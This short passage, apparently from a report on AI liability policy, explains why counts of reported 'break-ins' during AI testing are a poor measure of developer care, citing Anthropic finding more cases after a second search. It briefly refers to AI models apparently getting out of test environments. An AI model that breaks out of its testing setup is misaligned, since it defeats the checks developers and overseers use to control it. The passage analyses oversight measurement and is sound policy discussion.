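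To measure whether liability makes AI developers more careful, researchers would need to know how many tests each company ran and how thoroughly it checked them. Developers do not yet have to publish either. Counts of reported break-ins are not enough, because a developer that looks harder, as Anthropic did after its first search missed a case, may report more of them even while its tests become safer.
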